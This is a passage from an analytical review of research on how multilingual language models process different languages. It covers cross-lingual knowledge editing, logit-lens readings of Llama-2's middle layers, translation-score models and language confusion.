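A pivot would explain this easily, but the prompts may also have encouraged it, since the applicant in the example that Zhang and colleagues print is Johnson Smith from the University of Alberta. The training text is another possible cause. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that machine translations make up a large fraction of the web text in languages with less material online. A completely separate circuit that learned from such text would produce output that reads like a translation,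 even if it translated nothing.

Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, measured this style more systematically. They had six models describe 3,722 Wikipedia topics in English, French and Chinese, then compared the models' vocabulary and sentence structure with those of human writers. In 40,000 short word sequences, the pattern of pronoun, auxiliary and verb, as in "it was built", occurred 175 times in human English, 10 times in human Chinese and 56 times in Llama-3.1's Chinese. Qwen models, though from a Chinese company, wrote less natural Chinese than Llama-3.1. Guo and colleagues suspect this was because of the amount of synthetic text in Qwen's training data.

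Fairly light training also reduced the accent. Models were trained to prefer human Chinese answers over versions translated into English and back. For Llama-3.1's answers to questions, the distance from human sentence structure fell from 12.19 to 9.44, while its score on a Chinese knowledge test hardly changed (55.38% to 55.47%). Training this light seems unlikely to have rebuilt the model's whole organisation.

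Style can change with the instruction. For *Lost in Literalism* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked expert translators to mark unnatural passages in language models' translations. The share of GPT-4's translations with substantial problems fell from 43% to 25% when it polished its first attempt. The researchers traced the problem partly to the examples used to train models to translate, more than a third of which had similar faults.

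A model that uses language-neutral concepts can also produce Chinese with an English accent, if the stage that turns concepts into Chinese was trained on little native Chinese and falls back on English word order. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and one of 15 other languages, after filtering out sentences that mixed the two. The dominant language's grammar still influenced the other language. This makes wholly separate circuits less plausible for those models, but the grammar could carry over through either a pivot or shared codes.

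### English words in other languages' answers

Some models answer a Chinese question partly or wholly in English. This could happen because the model pivots through English and fails to translate its answer back, because a switch between separate language circuits is faulty, or because a shared hub's output stage uses English by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, appears to combine multilingual features with English as the default output.

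In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied these slips into the wrong language in Llama-3-8B. Averaged over 15 languages, only 36.5% of its responses had every line in the right language, compared with 96.8% for a version further trained on multilingual instructions. They then replaced only the first token of each slip in the original model's responses with the token the multilingual version would have produced, which raised the original model's figure to 68.9%.

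Many slips into the wrong language depended on a single word choice, which the rest of the answer then followed. Nie and colleagues traced these failures to the last few layers, where tokens of the intended language normally become more probable than English ones. A fault there can occur whether the earlier layers use English or language-neutral codes.

### What the model says about its own reasoning

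Zhang and colleagues treated ChatGPT's explanations as a partial view of its internal reasoning. They inferred that if the explanations in two languages were alike, the model had probably reasoned the same way in both. On the commonsense questions, the German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese explanations had an average similarity of 0.868 to the English ones and 0.849 to the French ones. Zhang and colleagues took the higher similarity to English as further evidence that ChatGPT depended on English.

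Their full set of scores makes that reading doubtful. The Japanese explanations were more similar to the German ones (0.850) than to the English ones (0.839), and so were the Chinese explanations (0.872 against 0.863). By the same reasoning, ChatGPT would be using German as a pivot for Japanese and Chinese, which nobody has proposed. The differences are probably too small to show a pivot of any kind.

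High similarity is also weak evidence for shared machinery. The explanations of the mathematics problems had similarities of 0.90 to 0.95, but there are few ways to explain a school arithmetic problem, and separate circuits could easily produce the same explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's cover letters in other languages were more similar to its English letters (0.818 to 0.865) than its English letters were to those of two other models (0.618 and 0.643). This shows that ChatGPT had a consistent way of writing letters, which it could have learned once or separately in each language.

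A more basic problem with explanations is that a model may describe a method it did not use. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when the researchers traced the circuits behind the answer, they found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

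Haiku's explanation need not be a lie. It learned to add by being trained to produce right answers, but it learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, and nothing in this process ensures that the explanation matches the circuit. Similarly, a model that reports translating a question into English first may be repeating what people say about speaking a second language. Self-reports can be accurate, and the same researchers found a case in which Haiku's written steps matched its computation of a square root. But they could distinguish the accurate report from the inaccurate one only by examining the model's internal computations.

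### The wrong kind of bat

English uses "bat" for both the animal and the sports equipment, while Chinese has separate words. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT in Chinese for a famous brand of baseball bat, but used 蝙蝠, the word for the animal. ChatGPT answered as if they had used the word for the equipment. When they replaced 蝙蝠 with 老虎 ("tiger"), it correctly replied that the question made no sense.

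This is the most informative of the signatures. An accuracy gap is likely under all three organisations, but confusing two things because they share an English name is much less likely without some influence from English. A pivot that turns both Chinese words into "bat" would make this mistake, whereas a Chinese speaker with no English would have no reason to connect flying mammals with baseball. The tiger question also rules out the simplest alternative, that ChatGPT ignored the noun and answered from the word "baseball".

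But English could have this influence without being a pivot. Machine translation often picks the wrong sense of a word, so Chinese web pages about baseball may well contain 蝙蝠 (the animal) where they should have 球棒 (a baseball bat). A separate Chinese circuit could learn the confusion from those pages. If the model instead uses language-neutral concepts, its codes for the two meanings might overlap because it learned them mostly from English text, where both are spelled "bat".

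ChatGPT may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it. A person who speaks both languages, and reads a Chinese question about a famous baseball 蝙蝠, might guess that someone had mistranslated "bat" and answer the intended question. That takes knowledge of English, but it doesn't require translating every Chinese sentence into English. ChatGPT used this kind of knowledge in another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a Chinese translation of the joke that a bicycle can't stand on its own because it is "two-tired". The pun disappears in Chinese, but ChatGPT explained, in Chinese, that the English words "two tires" sound like "too tired".

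A further control could test whether English is special. In French, "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", so a researcher could ask in Chinese which avocado to hire for a divorce. If the model answers about lawyers as readily as it answered about baseball bats, it can make or repair such confusions through French as well, and the bat example is poor evidence for an English pivot. If it does this only with English ambiguities, the case for a pivot is stronger, although translated training text could still explain the result. Researchers would also need to test many such words before drawing a conclusion.

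### Predicting translation scores

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models translate largely through an interlingua, a common code through which a system translates between any two languages. If so, a model that is good at French and Turkish should be good at translating between them, without a special mechanism for that pair.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B in 18 languages. As a measure of ability in a single language, they used GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice exam available in many languages. They scored translations with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Then they fitted two equations. The first predicts the score from source language $S$ to target language $T$ by adding up the model's abilities $l_S$ and $l_T$:

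$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T$$

The second equation adds an interaction term, $\beta_{ST}(l_S \cdot l_T)$, which lets the effect of ability in one language depend on ability in the other. The term made practically no difference to the fit. For Llama, the first equation explained 73.9% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.739$) and the second 74.1%. For Aya, both explained 51.0%.

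However, this term can detect only one kind of interaction. It would not pick up an advantage for translating between, say, Spanish and Portuguese because they are closely related, since that has nothing to do with the product of two exam scores. A second analysis is more informative here. Brinton and colleagues gave each language one number as a source and another as a target, and chose the numbers that best fitted the translation scores:

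$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$$

This explained 93.2% of the variation for Llama and 87.9% for Aya, leaving only 6.8% and 12.1% for chance and any effects specific to a pair.

Part of this good fit may come from BLEU. Changing the target language affected the scores far more than changing the source. For Llama, average scores varied 9.3 times as much across targets as across sources. BLEU counts exact matches with a human translation, and a good translation into a language with many word endings may match less often. The score would then depend heavily on the target language, regardless of how the model translated. Brinton and colleagues mention that BLEU may explain the difference between sources and targets.

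### Why the other organisations predict the same scores

Suppose that a model with language-neutral concepts keeps a fraction $r_S$ of a sentence's meaning when it reads language $S$, and a fraction $w_T$ when it writes language $T$. The quality of the translation is then

$$Q_{ST} = r_S w_T$$

For a pivot, let $r_S$ be the fraction that survives translation into English codes and $w_T$ the fraction that survives translation out of them. The formula is the same, except that both fractions are 1 for English because it needs no conversion.

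This is a product, while Brinton and colleagues fitted a sum, but the two are close if the languages don't differ too much. Write each fraction as an average plus a deviation, $r_S = \bar r + \delta_S$ and $w_T = \bar w + \varepsilon_T$. Then

$$Q_{ST} = \bar r \bar w + \bar w \delta_S + \bar r \varepsilon_T + \delta_S \varepsilon_T$$

and only the last term depends on the combination of languages. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.6 and both deviations are 0.1, the source language adds 0.06, the target language adds 0.08 and the last term adds 0.01.

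Separate circuits can also produce additive scores. In the extreme case, a model has a different circuit for each direction of translation, which for 24 languages means 552 circuits. Suppose that each circuit improves with the logarithm of the amount of translated text it learned from, $n_{ST}$, and that this amount is proportional to how much text exists in each of the two languages, so that $n_{ST} = k\,p_S\,p_T$. Then

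$$Q_{ST} = a + b \log n_{ST} = (a + b \log k) + b \log p_S + b \log p_T$$

This is exactly additive, although no two circuits have anything in common. Exam scores would also predict translation quality, because both tend to be higher in languages with more text.

English has a special role only in a pivot, but even in a pure pivot, pairs that include English need not do better than the additive prediction. Suppose that every language except English has a reading fraction of 0.8 and a writing fraction of 0.7. Translation between two of these languages then has a quality of 0.56, translation from English 0.70 and translation into English 0.80. An additive formula fits these scores exactly, with a base of 0.56, a bonus of 0.14 when English is the source and a bonus of 0.24 when it is the target. It would fail only for translation from English into English, which nobody scores. The fit of 93.2%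 is therefore not evidence against a pivot.

The equation based on exam scores offers a slightly better test because its number for English is not fitted to the translation scores, so English pairs could score higher than it predicts. Brinton and colleagues repeated their interaction tests without English and still found no significant interaction; the extra term never raised $R^2$ by more than 0.0038. This shows that including English had not masked an interaction among the other languages, but it doesn't measure how far English pairs depart from the prediction. A departure would also be ambiguous, because English probably appears in more translated text than any other language, which would improve separate English circuits too.

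Translation between languages other than English may be more revealing. French distinguishes "tu" from "vous" and German distinguishes "du" from "Sie", while English has only "you". Language-neutral concepts could carry this distinction from French to German, but a coarse English pivot would lose it. If a model uses language-neutral concepts, we should therefore expect a small advantage for pairs of languages that share a distinction English lacks. The additive equations leave out this kind of pair-specific effect. The advantage would barely change BLEU scores, since it affects only a few words in most texts.

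### Attention heads and training on Xhosa

Brinton and colleagues examined attention heads as well as scores. Attention heads are the components of each layer that move information from one token to another. For 56 translation directions among eight languages, they compared runs in which the model was given the right source sentence with runs in which it was given a different one. They then used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate how much each head contributed to the probability of the correct translation.

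Mostly the same heads mattered in every direction. Of Llama's ten strongest heads, nine ranked in the top 30 in all 56 directions, and the tenth did so in 55. This is considerable evidence against a separate set of heads for each language pair. But shared heads, like shared features, do not show whether the model uses a pivot language or language-neutral concepts.

The researchers then silenced the ten most helpful heads for each target language. BLEU fell in all eight languages, by roughly twice as much as when they silenced random heads in the same layers. The model also became worse at telling right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, again by more than with random heads, so the heads are useful for more than translation.

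The results for grammar were weaker. Brinton and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Silencing the translation heads reduced Llama's preference by 0.092 on average, against 0.069 for random heads. In Aya, silencing random heads reduced the preference more (0.045 against 0.026). They note that silencing the translation heads weakened the preference in every language, but the size of the effect gives little reason to think these heads are especially important for grammar.

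Their last experiment was on Xhosa, a South African language that the models handled poorly. They trained one copy of each model on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations, and another on ordinary unpaired text, 80% of it Xhosa and the rest English, French and German. For translation from Xhosa into English, Llama's BLEU score rose from 16.84 to 24.88 with the paired sentences and to 24.81 with the unpaired text, so the unpaired text gave 99% as much improvement as the paired sentences. For a smaller model, TinyAya-3B, it gave 73% as much.

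This is hard to explain if translation from Xhosa depends on a separate circuit that learns only from translations. We would expect it if the model already had a route from Xhosa to a code shared with English, and reading more Xhosa improved the first part of that route. The shared code could be language-neutral, as Brinton and colleagues propose, or the code for English.

In the other direction, from English into Xhosa, the unpaired text helped Llama less. It raised the score from 1.39 to 2.49, compared with 4.25 for paired sentences. TinyAya, however, did slightly better with the unpaired text (4.00 against 3.79). All these scores are low enough that the translations were poor, so the differences are hard to interpret. Brinton and colleagues expect that models use a mixture of mechanisms, including some specific to translation, and do not claim that an interlingua is the only route.

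## Editing a fact in one language and testing it in twelve others

A model can correctly give Alan Turing's birthplace as London in both English and Russian whether it stores the fact once or has a separate copy for each language. Matching answers therefore don't show that the fact is stored once, but Xing, He and colleagues (2024) make roughly that inference in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*. They score how similar a model's answers are in meaning across 12 languages, and present the score as a test of how uniformly the model stores and expresses knowledge.

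Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tried to tell these cases apart by changing the fact. Suppose they use an English prompt to edit the model so that it says Turing was born in Vienna, then ask it in Russian. If the Russian answer also changes to Vienna, the two languages rely on something in common. If the answer is still London, the languages seem to have separate copies of the fact. This is the same edit as in the toy systems, but in a real network nobody knows exactly which entry to change.

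### Measuring consistency and sharing

Ifergan and colleagues define two conditional probabilities. Let $K_a$ be the set of facts that the model answers correctly in language $a$. Consistency is the share of these that it also answers correctly in language $b$:

$$C(a,b) = \frac{|K_a \cap K_b|}{|K_a|}$$

Now let $E_{a \to b}$ be the set of facts for which an edit made in language $a$ produces the false answer in language $b$. Representation sharing is the share of successful edits that carry over:

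$$SR(a,b) = \frac{|E_{a \to a} \cap E_{a \to b}|}{|E_{a \to a}|}$$

For example, suppose a model knows 200 facts in Italian and 120 of them in Hindi as well, so consistency from Italian to Hindi is 60%. A researcher then edits 100 of the Italian facts. The edit works in Italian for 80 of them, and the false answer also appears in Hindi for 8 of those 80, so sharing is 10%.

Even before the edit, the model got 40% of the Italian facts wrong in Hindi, so it is fairer to count only the facts it got right in both languages than to subtract one number from the other. If the edited facts are typical, at most 10/60 of the facts it got right in both languages, or about 17%, carried over.

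### How ROME and MEMIT change the weights

Two of the three editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, change the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They treat it as a memory. Its first half turns the hidden state at the end of "Alan Turing" into a list of numbers called a key, $k$. Its second half multiplies the key by a table of weights, $W$, to get a value, $Wk$, which carries information about Turing. ROME then works as follows:

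1. Choose a layer that seems important for recalling facts.
2. Run the prompt and record the key for Turing.
3. Search for a new value, $v^*$, that makes the model answer "Vienna".
4. Change $W$ so that Turing's key produces $v^*$, while disturbing the values for other keys as little as possible.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, use the formula for the last step to work out what happens in another language. Let $r = v^* - Wk$ be the change the edit has to make, and let $M$ be a matrix that summarises the keys the model normally produces. The change to the weights is

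$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^\top M^{-1}}{k^\top M^{-1} k}$$

Multiplying this by $k$ gives exactly $r$, as intended. But a Russian prompt produces a different key, $k'$, and for that key the edit adds only

$$\Delta W k' = \alpha r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k^\top M^{-1} k'}{k^\top M^{-1} k}$$

If the two keys are the same, $\alpha$ is 1 and the whole edit reaches Russian. If they have little in common, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and almost none of it does.

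MEMIT applies the same idea to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. The third method, fine-tuning, trains the middle layers on the prompt and its false answer.

### Results in 13 languages

Ifergan and colleagues collected about 35,000 facts from the database Wikidata, covering 14 relations such as birthplace and birth year. They wrote each relation in three wordings in each of 13 languages. By their count, the languages use seven scripts, with Hindi and Bengali treated as sharing one. The models all had about 7 billion parameters: the multilingual BLOOM, the Chinese-English Qwen, the mainly English Llama-2 and Mistral, and versions of Llama-2 further trained in Chinese and of Mistral further trained in Hebrew. For each language, the researchers picked 500 facts that the model knew and replaced each answer with one from another fact of the same kind, such as a different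 city.

BLOOM had the highest average consistency and sharing between languages with different scripts, at 36% and 8.4%. By the calculation above, edits carried over for at most about 23% of the facts it could recall in both languages. The gap between consistency and sharing was smaller for languages with the same script, where Mistral had the highest averages, at 54.7% and 37.6%.

The two measures can also rank language pairs in opposite orders. Consistency was higher between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic ones (Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian), but edits spread more easily among the Cyrillic ones. This is probably because consistency depends heavily on how much the model knows in the second language. A fact known in a Cyrillic language had a 40–60% chance of being known in a Latin-script one, but there was only a 10–20% chance in the other direction.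 A model that knows a great deal in English will also know most of its Russian facts in English, whether or not it stores them in the same place for both languages.

The paper also estimates how much models would gain from sharing all their knowledge across languages, but its abstract and results section give different figures. On average, the models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language and 27.6% in their best language. The results section puts the possible gain for the best language at 53%, which is about right ($42.5/27.6 = 1.54$). The abstract puts it at 150%, apparently because someone reported the ratio as an increase. An increase of 150% would bring the best language to 69%, far above the 42.5% that the models knew in all 13 languages combined. The 150% figure is still in the abstract of the published version, *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2025). Even 53% may be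 a little high, because 13 languages with three wordings each give a model up to 39 attempts at a fact, and some of the right answers will be lucky guesses.

### When an edit does not carry over

Later papers sometimes read these results more strongly than they deserve. *Skill Issue* (2026), for instance, cites Ifergan and colleagues for the claim that consistent knowledge is often "stored twice rather than shared". A failed transfer would show this only if the edit had replaced everything the model stored about the fact, and edits often don't carry over even to another wording in the same language. The figures for Mistral are:

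| Edited in | Tested in | ROME | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English, all wordings | 66% | 30% |
| English | French | 42% | 15% |
| English | Chinese | 1% | 1% |
| Bulgarian | Bulgarian, all wordings | 69% | 38% |
| Bulgarian | Ukrainian | 55% | 28% |
| Bulgarian | English | 21% | 15% |

Fine-tuning changed the answer to the exact English prompt 98% of the time, but the false answer appeared only 30% of the time across English wordings. It is implausible that this gap exists because Mistral has a separate memory for each English sentence about Turing's birthplace. The absolute rate at which an edit carries over to other languages therefore partly measures how well the editing method works.

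Ifergan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the three methods' results and took this as a sign that their findings do not depend on the method. The correlation suggests that the ranking of language pairs is robust, but the table shows that the levels vary with the method. All three methods also change the middle layers, so they could miss the same things.

Still, weak editing can't explain the whole pattern. With ROME, the French rate is 64% of the English rate, but the Chinese rate is under 2%. Something about Chinese reduces the edit's effect far more than a change of wording does.

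Verma and colleagues looked for the cause in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared $r$, the change made by an English edit, with the change needed to edit the fact directly in another language. An English edit can't supply the part of the second change that is at right angles to $r$. For 21 facts, they measured the size of this missing part relative to $r$. It was 0.83 for German, 0.94 for Hindi and 1.03 for Chinese, but it was also 0.72 for an English paraphrase. Most of the mismatch therefore appears without any change of language.

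Verma and colleagues also trained the model to give a subject more similar hidden states in different languages. For Hindi, $\alpha$ rose from 0.025 to 0.618, meaning that much more of the English edit carried over. Yet the model preferred the false answer in Hindi about as often as before (50.2% of cases, up from 49.6%), and in German it did so less often (61.2%, down from 72.6%). They conclude that similar hidden states are not enough for an edit to change answers in other languages, and state that failed edits do not rule out shared representations.

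One possible explanation is that the edit changes the model's English output rather than its stored information about Turing. The search for $v^*$ favours any change that makes the model produce the English word "Vienna". *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found through activation patching that models represent the subject and the relation in largely language-independent form, but extract the answer in a language-specific way. An edit that mainly made the English word more likely could therefore leave a shared record of Turing, and the Russian answer, unchanged. The paper recommends also editing the later MLPs, which help extract the answer.

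In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) draw the stronger conclusion that Llama-3-8B stores its knowledge in separate regions for each language. They compiled 1,010 facts in Chinese, with English counterparts, and edited up to 1,000 at a time in each language. The weight changes for the two languages were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.027 to 0.042 (0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction). Editing in both languages at once changed the weights by nearly the sum of the two separate changes.

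But the sum is close to what MEMIT's formula would produce anyway. If $K$ collects the keys and $R$ the required changes, the formula is

$$\Delta W = R K^\top (M + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

MEMIT scales $M$ up to protect existing knowledge. When $M$ is much larger than $KK^\top$, the changes for two groups of facts are roughly additive, whether the groups are in Chinese and English or both in English. The right angles are more interesting, but to attribute them to language we need to know the angle between edits made through two English wordings of the same fact. Judging by the English paraphrases that Verma and colleagues tested, that angle may be large too.

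Transfer also depends on the editing method. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its own method, LangEdit, can spread to languages in which nobody had edited the fact. A low rate of transfer with MEMIT therefore does not set an upper limit on how much the languages share.

### Consistency without editing

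If editing is this unreliable, we might instead test consistency by controlling what a model is trained on. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They continued training a small English model, with 572 million parameters, on Persian. They trained one version on the full Persian text and another on the same text without any sentences that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. Each test question had five possible answers, with the wrong ones chosen to be plausible.

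The first version chose the right answer in Persian for 59.7% of the facts it answered correctly in English, the same measure as $C$. The second version scored 39.9%, and the original English model, with no Persian training, scored 27.5%. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower the score (61.6%). So about 20 of the 32 percentage points that Persian training added depended on Persian text about those subjects, rather than on knowledge carried over from English.

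This is good evidence that consistency can come from learning a fact twice, though a model could still store what it learns from both languages in one place. The low transfer is harder to interpret because the second version had never seen the subjects' names in Persian, and might have failed to connect an unfamiliar spelling with a fact it could otherwise have used. Oji and colleagues added the names back in uninformative sentences, which lowered the score to 35.6%, but such sentences wouldn't teach the model whom a name refers to.

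Inconsistent answers across languages do not establish that a model stores facts separately for each language, either. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) traces inconsistency mainly to the step where a model switches to the output language, and improves consistency by bypassing computations in the final layers. *Bridging the Language Gap* examines questions that require several facts, and likewise concludes that a model that answers correctly in English but fails in another language still has the relevant knowledge.

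Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, link inconsistency across languages to a model's intermediate layers. They gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes and used the logit lens to measure whether hidden states favoured answers in the question's language or their English translations. In languages whose hidden states leaned away from English, answers tended to be less accurate and to agree less with those in other languages. Larger models leaned away from English more, but their performance often suffered less from it. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, the correlation between leaning away from English and consistency was −0.4 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.0 for the largest. On another test covering only ten languages, it was −0.9 for both.

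Lim and colleagues then added the average difference between English and non-English hidden states to the model's activations. This made answers more like the English ones and improved the smaller models' performance, while pushing in the opposite direction made performance worse. The intervention gives better evidence than the correlations do that the internal difference affects the answers. But they call the region nearest to English a "shared semantic space", and moving towards English would also help if the model used English as a pivot.

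Agreement on wrong answers is probably a better clue than agreement on right ones, since separate copies of a fact are less likely to share a mistake than a correct answer. On mMMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, the smallest Qwen model was right 47.8% of the time. When it was wrong in one language, it chose the same wrong option in a second language 44% of the time. Independent answers would match about 17% of the time (the 52.2% error rate divided among three wrong options). But some wrong options are plausible in any language, so separate circuits could also produce the same errors.

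This may help explain an earlier result that seems to conflict with Ifergan and colleagues' finding. According to Xing and colleagues, a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues found that edits carried over only to languages highly consistent with English. The study's measure compared the model's full ranking of possible answers, including the wrong ones, so it may have been more sensitive to mechanisms the languages share than a count of correct answers would be.

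### When an edit does carry over

A successful transfer is more informative than a failed one, because editing one of two wholly separate copies of a fact would leave the other unchanged. The 28% of BLOOM's Italian edits that carried over to Hindi are hard to explain if the two languages share nothing inside the model. *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models* also found that the neurons associated with particular facts overlap heavily between languages.

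However, the languages may share a spelling rather than a concept. "Alan Turing" is spelled the same in English and French, so the two prompts can produce similar keys even if the model does little to connect the languages. The false answers are often spelled the same too. Ifergan and colleagues found that birth and death years transferred well, and numerals look the same in most of their languages. They suspect that the way models split text into tokens contributes to the advantage of shared scripts. To separate spelling from meaning, a researcher could compare names that English and French spell alike with names they spell differently, such as "London" and "Londres".

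As in the toy systems, either a pivot or language-neutral concepts could produce a successful transfer, but the pattern of transfers might help distinguish them. If the model answered in both Bulgarian and Ukrainian from an English store of facts, an edit to that store should change the English answer too. In Mistral, edits made in Bulgarian with ROME transferred to Ukrainian 55% of the time and to English only 21%. This is some evidence against a pure English pivot, but the edits might also have favoured a Cyrillic spelling of the false answer, which would raise the transfer rate to Ukrainian but not to English.

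## English words in the middle layers of Llama-2

Editing a fact can show that two languages share something inside a model, but not whether what they share is English. Another approach is to check which language the hidden states between the input and the output correspond to. Wendler and colleagues did this in 2024 for the three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Many people already assumed the answer was English. The paper quotes a 2023 Estonian news article that described a chatbot as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment.

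### From "fleur" to 花

Their main tool was the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix $U$ and the softmax to the hidden state after an earlier layer $j$:

$$P_j(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h_{n,j}}}{\sum_s e^{u_s \cdot h_{n,j}}}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of $U$ for token $t$, called the token's output vector. The product $u_t \cdot h_{n,j}$ is large when the hidden state points in a similar direction to that vector.

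A typical prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and 雪 (snow), followed by "fleur" (flower) and an opening quotation mark. The next token should be 花. The prompt contains no English, but when Wendler and colleagues applied the lens to the 7-billion-parameter model, the intermediate layers gave "flower" before the final layer gave 花.

To repeat this on many words, they needed answers that clearly belong to one language, unlike a token such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, so they could compare $P_j(\text{flower})$ with $P_j(\text{花})$ at every layer. The two don't add up to 1, since other tokens receive some of the probability. They ran the same tests with German, French and Russian words, leaving out any that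 started with the same token as the English word.

Besides translating, the models had to repeat a Chinese word and fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, such as one describing something people use to play football and basketball. In translation and gap-filling, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and fell, and the Chinese word's probability overtook it and peaked in the last five layers.

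The gap-filling result is more interesting than the translation result because translation requires the model to move between languages. In the gap-filling task, both the question and the answer were in Chinese, but the right English word still appeared before the Chinese one. There would be no obvious reason for this if Llama-2 handled Chinese in a wholly separate circuit, so the result is evidence against separate circuits. However, a readout can't show that the later layers use the English word.

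### Three phases in the 70-billion-parameter model

Wendler and colleagues then asked how much of the hidden state the English word accounts for. They used two further measurements. One was entropy, which describes how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_t P_j(t) \log_2 P_j(t)$$

The entropy would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and 1 bit if only two tokens were possible and equally likely.

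The other was "token energy", which measures how well a hidden state lines up with output vectors in general. It compares the average squared cosine between the hidden state and every output vector with the average squared cosine between pairs of output vectors:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\operatorname{mean}_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

A hidden state would have a token energy of 100% if it were as close to the output vectors as those vectors typically are to one another.

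For translation into Chinese, the 80 layers of the largest model fell into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

In the middle phase, the lens assigns most of its probability to a few tokens, with the English word ranked first. Token energy doesn't rise until the Chinese word becomes more probable than the English one. Before then, the hidden state is close enough to "flower" for the lens to rank it first, but most of it still points away from the output vectors.

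Wendler and colleagues propose that the first 40 layers build up the meaning of the input, for instance by joining the pieces of words that the tokeniser has split. The next 30 layers represent concepts. A concept lies near all the words that could express it, but nearest to the English one, because so much of the training data was in English. At this stage the hidden state also carries other information, including context and the language to answer in. The last ten layers turn the concept into a Chinese word and drop information that isn't needed to predict the next token. On this account, the model's common language is concepts, and the concepts are biased toward English. Wendler and colleagues allow that English might still be called a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

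### Why a neutral concept could look English

The logit lens can only return tokens. Llama-2's vocabulary has no entry for the concept of a flower apart from the words for it, so even a completely language-neutral code would come out as a word in some language. Which word appears depends on the directions of the output vectors. The ratio between the two probabilities makes this clear, because the sum over all the other tokens cancels out:

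$$\frac{P_j(\text{flower})}{P_j(\text{花})} = e^{\,h \cdot (u_{\text{flower}} - u_{\text{花}})}$$

The choice between English and Chinese therefore depends on how far the hidden state points in one direction, in a space of 8,192 dimensions for the largest model. Hidden states in that model have a length of about 90, and output vectors average 1.52. If the vectors for "flower" and 花 are roughly at right angles, their difference has a length of about 2.15. For the lens to make "flower" 100 times as likely as 花, the exponent has to be 4.6, which requires a cosine of only 0.024 between the hidden state and that difference. That direction would then account for less than 0.1% of the hidden state's squared length, so the lens could give English much higher odds even if the hidden state were almost entirely about something else.

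Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that information the model uses for intermediate calculations, but that is not directly relevant to the next word, appears in their lens results only as noise.

Low token energy doesn't rule out a pivot either, because a pivot's internal English code doesn't have to resemble the output vectors of English words. When Llama-2 reads an English sentence, its middle layers presumably also hold context and other information that no single output word expresses, so their token energy might be just as low. The measurement is evidence against a model that produces the English word "flower" internally and then starts again from that word. It is consistent with both an English internal code and a language-neutral one, a situation much like that of toy systems B and C once their labels are removed.

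The vocabulary also affects the readings in other ways. On the repetition task, Chinese rose together with English or faster, whereas English tended to rise first in the other languages. Wendler and colleagues suspect the tokeniser, since all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. A language may look more dependent on English if the tokeniser splits its words. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) gives only "English" and "non-English" readings for models that reason in Japanese, because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that single tokens can't distinguish them. A model's hidden states for a picture, which isn't in any language, can also decode to English words.

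Training also does not prepare the middle layers to be read with the lens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, warns that lens readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers, and uses only the last ten layers. Basirat cites work by Belrose and colleagues in which the lens failed on BLOOM, often just returning the model's input token.

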